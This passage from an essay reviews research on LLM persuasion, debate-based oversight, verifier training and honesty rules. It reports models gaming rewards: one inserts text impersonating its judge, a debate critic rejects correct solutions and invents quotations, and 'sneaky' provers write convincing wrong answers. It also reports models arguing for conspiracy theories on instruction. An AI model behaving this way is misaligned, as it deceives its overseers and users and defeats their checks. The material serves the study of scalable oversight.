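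The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to support the conspiracy theory it was told to promote in only 21 per cent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent and refused in 15.6 per cent. People assigned to hear its case for a conspiracy theory believed the theory 14.0 points less afterwards, and only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. The instructions had not asked for accuracy, so this behaviour must have come from how OpenAI built the model. The same company's GPT-4o had complied 97 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the differences between companies may have changed.

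### What people would say in public

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, true claims persuaded much better than false ones. After hearing the case against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After hearing the case for a theory from Claude or Grok, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no detectable increase in that share, and GPT-5.2 produced a large fall.

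The first three models had changed people's private beliefs about as much in either direction, so the gap must have another cause. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can harm their reputation. Someone who half believes a theory may keep quiet about it, but can safely share a rebuttal. Nobody would read these posts, but earlier studies found that such stated intentions are a fair guide to what people share.

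The posts are some reason for hope about public debate, but a chatbot's effect on its user's private beliefs still depended mainly on which side it took. When someone asks an ordinary question, the effect will therefore depend on which side the chatbot takes when it hasn't been told to take one, which these experiments did not test.

### When people can tell

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because most people have already heard that they are suspect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions with a known answer, mostly about physics and probability. Students answered 30 of these and then discussed five with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

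The first experiment ended with a question the student was unsure about, and the researchers had the chatbot disagree with the student's answer. The chatbot persuaded students 76 per cent of the time when it was right and 82 per cent when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant. Students' accuracy fell slightly, from 51 per cent before the conversations to 47 per cent after.

True claims did persuade better on the first question students discussed, one they had felt very confident about. Across two experiments, the chatbot talked them out of a wrong answer 84 per cent of the time and out of a right one 57 per cent of the time. The comparison was unplanned, but the result makes sense. People who know a subject can check an argument against their knowledge and recognise a good explanation of their own mistake, while people who know little, like the audience in the *Gorgias* that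 knows no medicine, have only the argument to go on.

Experience with the chatbot did not help by itself either. In one experiment, students never found out whether their answers were right. A chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them on the fifth question 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that had always been right. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61 per cent for the chatbot that had been wrong and 95 per cent for the one that had been right. Jones and colleagues note that such feedback is often late, ambiguous or missing outside the laboratory, especially on political and historical questions. Research described in McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026) found that users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong.

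### Does the best bullshitter win?

Coeckelbergh fears that chatbots will change what people care about as well as what they believe. If machines seem indifferent to truth, people may conclude that everyone is bullshitting and stop caring about truth themselves. They would then lack the common ground to agree on what their problems are or how to solve them, and one political claim would seem as good as another. Power would go to whoever had the best rhetoric, with AI's help if necessary, or as he puts it, "The best bullshitter wins." Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he adds that authoritarian movements thrive when people no longer distinguish fact from fiction.

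How much a democracy would lose depends on what its citizens have to do. In the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view, they only choose between competing leaders, which takes little knowledge. Habermas and other defenders of public deliberation want citizens to debate policy and change their minds for good reasons, which they cannot do without reliable information.

The experiments support part of this argument. A chatbot allowed to lie could convince undecided people of a falsehood about as easily as of the truth. But these people still behaved as if they cared about the truth. They changed their minds when given what sounded like evidence, changed them back when they learned it was false, and hesitated to repeat their new beliefs in public. Public debate could therefore suffer before people become cynical about truth, and urging them to care more about it would not be enough to protect them.

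Coeckelbergh's conclusion also assumes that one side is better at bullshit than the other. If both sides can use the same chatbots, and those chatbots argue equally well for either, rhetorical skill no longer determines who wins. The winner may be the side that reaches more people, or the side the chatbots will argue for. Costello and colleagues think truth could even have an advantage where chatbots compete, because people repeat rebuttals more readily than conspiracy theories. However, we cannot tell from a single conversation whether years of using chatbots would weaken people's concern for truth, which is the change Coeckelbergh has in mind.

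### A few suppliers of arguments

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) is mainly concerned with who controls the chatbots. McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, compares persuasive AI to the sophists because it will argue for almost any conclusion without holding any view of its own. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks for a fair sample. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments". An LLM can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, with far less time and effort than people need, but only a handful of companies can afford to build and run the leading models. Those companies could crowd out other suppliers and decide which arguments people come across.

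McKenna extends this worry to companies that use real evidence to argue for conclusions they believe, because they may be wrong and nobody else could match their output. The worry also does not require chatbots to persuade much better than people do, and McKenna doubts they ever will, since people are naturally wary of being misled.

In the third conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o kept almost entirely to accurate claims and still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false, because it chose which facts they heard. The contrast between GPT-5.2 and the other models also shows how much depends on a company's decisions. OpenAI's choices kept people from hearing a false case for a conspiracy theory, but a company could use the same power to withhold a good case for something true.

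Other evidence is less favourable to McKenna. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a small open model could match one version of GPT-4o, so a campaign doesn't need a giant company's resources to build a persuasive chatbot. The big companies' advantage may come more from the millions of people who already use their products. The corrections also worked because a second chatbot disagreed with the first, which suggests that competition between sources can undo a good deal of harm if people hear more than one.

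McKenna also seems too confident that people are wary. In a third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students defended correct answers they had been, on average, 95 per cent sure of, and the chatbot still talked them out of 42 per cent of those answers. Students in a study have less at stake than voters or patients, and may change their minds more easily. But if people are easier to persuade than McKenna supposes, control over the supply of arguments matters more.

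Requiring companies to use persuasive AI only for true conclusions would be difficult because people disagree about which conclusions are true. McKenna imagines a health service that uses chatbots to encourage vaccination. People who trust the vaccine will see this as a public service, but those who doubt it will call it propaganda and may campaign against the technology. The theories in the conspiracy experiments were easier to judge, since an automated fact-check could class nine in ten of them as false.

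## Ways to make persuasion depend on accuracy

In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot could make a false case about as convincing as a true one, because nobody was there to contradict it. Training a model to persuade people might work better if an opponent could expose its false claims, or if an automated check withheld the reward for them. Researchers have tried both. Companies have also written honesty rules for their chatbots, and some scholars want truthfulness to be a legal requirement.

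### Debate before a judge who knows less

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the best-known method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each model to look for mistakes in the other's case. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. At the time, the researchers had tested only a simple version with images of handwritten digits and did not know whether debate would work in ordinary language.

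Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, but the judge did not. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and a program marked whether each quotation came from the story. For comparison, a single adviser defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

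| Judge | Correct without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An LLM judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so the debate conveyed much, but not all, of what a judge without the story was missing.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-N selection, in which a model that had not read the story picked the most convincing of several arguments. LLM judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

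### Why an opponent changes the result

Suppose a single adviser defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Then

judge's accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 70 per cent. A more persuasive adviser might get the judge to accept 90 per cent of the right answers but reject only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to 60 per cent. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. Khan and colleagues found that advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. They suggest that preference training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve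 at arguing for wrong ones.

In a debate, the judge cannot accept both answers, so skill that helps both sides equally cancels out. The researchers rated the debaters with Elo, a system for ranking chess players, and gave each model one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − W)/400))

R is the rating of the debater with the right answer and W is the rating of its opponent. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap, R − W, so it stays the same if both debaters gain 100 points. If the gap grows from 100 to 200 points, accuracy rises from 64 to 76 per cent. In the experiment, more persuasive models had larger gaps.

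A likely reason is that the story contained better quotations for the right answer, and skilled debaters were better at finding them. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations. So the experiment found the truth advantage Aristotle expected in court, but that advantage may have depended on the program that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

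### Where the gain shrinks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the same arrangements on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with LLMs as judges. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser on every kind of task, but the adviser was wrong half the time and so was easy to beat. Judges did clearly better with a debate than alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and even then the weakest judge did not benefit. When everyone had the same information, the gain was small or absent, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than alone.

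A chatbot normally chooses its own answer, so the researchers also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have given itself. The adviser chose correctly on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the kind of task, and the judge tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at spotting the adviser's wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Because most of the adviser's answers were right, the judge's overall accuracy was no higher with an opponent, and it was lower on the reading tasks.

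A debate may not be worth the trouble for somebody who just wants an answer. It may be more useful in training, where a judge who accepts a model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them. In later experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped only when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### People with opinions of their own

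The judges in these experiments had no reason to care which answer won. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical masks, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles, and the researchers gave the model relevant sources to cite.

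In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In each of these experiments, debate improved accuracy and a single adviser did not.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
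|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser did a good deal of harm that is not visible in the averages. When people in the COVID-19 experiment started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49 per cent still had it at the end. However, debate did not clearly help sceptics more than the adviser did. They improved with both, and the difference could be due to chance.

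The rise in the experiment by Carro and colleagues looks larger, but the debate group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of their improvement may have come from reconsidering a bad first guess. Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

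LLM judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. This matters because training a model takes far more verdicts than people can give, so developers will want an LLM to judge most debates.

### Rhetoric in front of a judge

An opponent can point out a bad argument, but the judge still has to recognise it as bad. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can still win debates. Two LLMs debated a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to repeat an early framing of the case, use professional jargon, include logical fallacies or run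 longer. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. They worked for both true and false accusations, so a model trained on such verdicts would learn to use them whichever side it was on. The experiment was too small to show which devices worked. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because it included only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one LLM judge.

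Only 30 per cent of participants who could have spotted the manipulated side did so. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other participants. The order of speeches seemed to matter too. People named the real culprit 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves.

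Disputes about values are harder still, because there is no agreed correct answer to check arguments against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debates on subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. This tendency might reward a model for saying what it believes, but it doesn't ensure that the belief is right.

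### Training a model to win debates

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments use models that are already trained. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models by having them debate copies of themselves. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, although nobody had told the models which answers were correct. Training single advisers to convince the judge produced no similar gain.

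In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. In the ordinary version, the model earned its reward by convincing the judge. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the verdict. If the first model's reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

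Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to insert comments impersonating the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so about 90 per cent of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked later and stayed near its peak. The best accuracy reached was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

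The difference at the peak is small, but the steadier accuracy is useful because developers who train a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop.

Training did not make the critic honest, though. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed them. In early trials, the critic also wrote longer and longer criticisms, which persuaded the judge almost every time. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms, which also makes subtle mistakes harder to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped undo the harm.

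Debating an opponent close to a sophist made the solver more accurate. This worked in mathematics, where a correct solution can withstand a lot of bad criticism. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but false arguments to be harder for an LLM judge to detect when a question has no objective answer.

### Arguments nobody can check

In theory, the judge of a debate need not understand the whole dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large computer program. One model writes the program, and another argues that a particular function gives the wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a single step that relies on outside software. The disagreement narrows to which version of that software is installed, which a person can check quickly without reading the rest of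 the program.

A dishonest debater can defeat this method by breaking an easy question into many claims that nobody can check. The opponent may know that one of the claims must be false but not know which one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it occurred in earlier trials as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which a prover breaks the question into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each one a probability. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show which one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

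Some correct arguments lose under these rules because small doubts about each step add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent claims all being true. If each claim is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but if each is 95 per cent likely, that falls to about 60 per cent. The proof therefore guarantees success only for honest provers who can find an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities. It also relies on human judgement to settle the final small questions, and the detective stories suggest that rhetoric could affect that judgement too.

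### Rewards for answers that pass a check

Developers don't need a judge who might be fooled when a program can test the answer. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a fluent but invalid proof gets no reward, even if it would convince many people.

An answer can pass a check and still be hard for people to assess. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make solutions to school mathematics problems correct and easy to check. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. The "helpful" prover earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover earned one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then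 trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

The helpful prover was rewarded only for solutions that were both convincing and correct, and people with little time became better at recognising its solutions as correct. This shows that training a model to convince need not work against truth. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to judge, though it produced somewhat more accurate solutions than training for both goals. But the method also produced a model that was good at writing convincing wrong solutions, and people became worse at catching those.

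This needs thousands of questions with known answers. Mathematics and programming can supply them, but Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and conflicts between values among the tasks that cannot. Personal questions are also difficult because the chatbot hears only one side. If someone asks whether they were unfair to their sister, no test can recover the sister's account. A question about immigration policy may involve a dozen facts that a program could look up, but the answer also depends on which facts the chatbot chooses and how much each should count.

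Even in mathematics, a reward for the right final answer also goes to a model that reached it by faulty reasoning.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Kalai and colleagues proposed test rules that deduct points for confident mistakes, and developers can use the same idea in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model state its confidence along with its answer and rewarded it with

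reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the model has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.60. If it says 80 per cent, the average is 0.64, the most it can get with that answer.

More generally, a model with a probability p of being right earns the highest average reward, p², by stating exactly p. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Understating its confidence lowers its average reward as much as overstating it by the same amount. This removes the incentive to sound surer than the evidence allows, a habit that the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had in effect rewarded.

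The formula still requires someone to determine whether c is 1 or 0, so it can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but not an opinion about whether a policy is just. A model can also state an honest probability for each claim it makes while leaving out claims that would hurt its case.

### Honesty rules and what models do

For questions that no program can check, developers depend more on written rules. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead or flatter users, and not to steer them towards the model's own agenda, for example by leaving out relevant viewpoints. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out even white lies. It says Claude may influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit their psychological weaknesses.

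The constitution does not count a persuasive essay as a lie if the user asked for one, since both the user and Claude know that Claude is not giving its own view. This is sensible for a student preparing for a debate, but it suits a campaign's chatbot poorly, because the campaign asks for the persuasion and a voter receives it.

The evidence on whether models follow such rules is mixed. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually would not argue for a conspiracy theory when told to, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published honesty rules, so the published rules alone cannot explain the difference.

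One reason rules fail may be that the reward conflicts with them. In the mathematics debates, the critic was told to be fair but rewarded for winning, and it learned to follow the reward. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. These instructions were in a prompt, and rules that developers build into training may hold up better. But a rule against flattery is likely to work best when the reward supports it, for example through a penalty for endorsing false beliefs. An instruction alone can still help, as the order to use only accurate information did in the conspiracy experiments.

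### The American "truth-seeking" requirement

The US government has tried to use its purchasing power. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars it from favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas; its example is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

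The first principle covers much of what critics of rhetoric machines want, including honest uncertainty. But the budget office asked suppliers mainly for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers, which are weak evidence of accuracy. The second principle creates a conflict of interest, because the government that buys the model also decides what counts as dogma. A company that wants the contract has a reason to please the administration. Preference training can already reward pleasing the rater over being accurate, and the administration would be a more powerful rater.

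### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose such a duty for companies that provide LLMs, whoever their customers are. They worry less about obvious inventions than about what they call careless speech, meaning small errors, oversimplifications and one-sided answers in a confident tone. Readers may never notice these flaws, which could make public knowledge poorer and more uniform over the years.

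They found few duties to tell the truth in European Union law. Those duties mostly bind particular professions or public bodies and rarely apply to private companies. Laws against defamation or discrimination protect identifiable victims, and careless speech often has none. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamation over its search engine's autocomplete suggestions. No human author wrote those suggestions, which makes them similar to a chatbot's answers.

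Their proposed duty would require companies to reduce careless speech, align their models more closely with reliable sources, and draw on a representative range of those sources. The public would help decide how to do this through open and democratic processes. They consider disclaimers inadequate. Microsoft, for example, told users to double-check the facts but advertised its Bing chatbot as "like having a research assistant".

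The German case is hard to extend to the whole proposal. A defamed person can point to the false suggestion and the harm it did, but the harm from careless speech is gradual and hard to measure, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. A court would therefore struggle to decide how much carelessness breaks the law. A duty to follow reliable sources could also conflict with a duty to represent many views. Including more views can make an answer less accurate when experts agree, and following the most established source can hide disagreement among them.

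McKenna's problem that people dispute which conclusions are true also applies here, except that a court or regulator would have to decide instead of the company. A narrower duty would avoid much of this problem, because enforcing it would not require anyone to settle a political argument. A law could require companies to measure and publish how often their models invent sources, agree with users' errors or overstate their confidence.

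### Coeckelbergh's remedies

Coeckelbergh ends his paper with four proposals, which he says are mostly well known. Researchers should work out rules for how LLMs handle knowledge and truth, and turn them into technical standards, labels and incentives. Governments should make companies follow the rules, since he thinks too much is now left to the large technology firms. Journalists should host real debates in which people look for common ground, which may require changes in who owns the media. Schools should teach students about the limits of LLMs and prepare them to take part in democracy beyond voting.

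He gives no details of the rules, but the experiments suggest that some could cover grading a model by users' approval alone, which is risky when users cannot check its answers. Independent journalism acts somewhat like the opponent in a debate, since it gives people a source that the chatbot's maker does not control. That works only if people consult it, and someone satisfied with a chatbot's answer has little reason to.

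The case for education is harder to assess. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned to distrust a chatbot that was always wrong only after they saw the correct answers, so a general warning that chatbots make mistakes may not help much. Teaching people what to look for might help more. In the detective debates, readers whose explanations focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But those readers may already have been better at the task, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing people to the evidence would make them more accurate.
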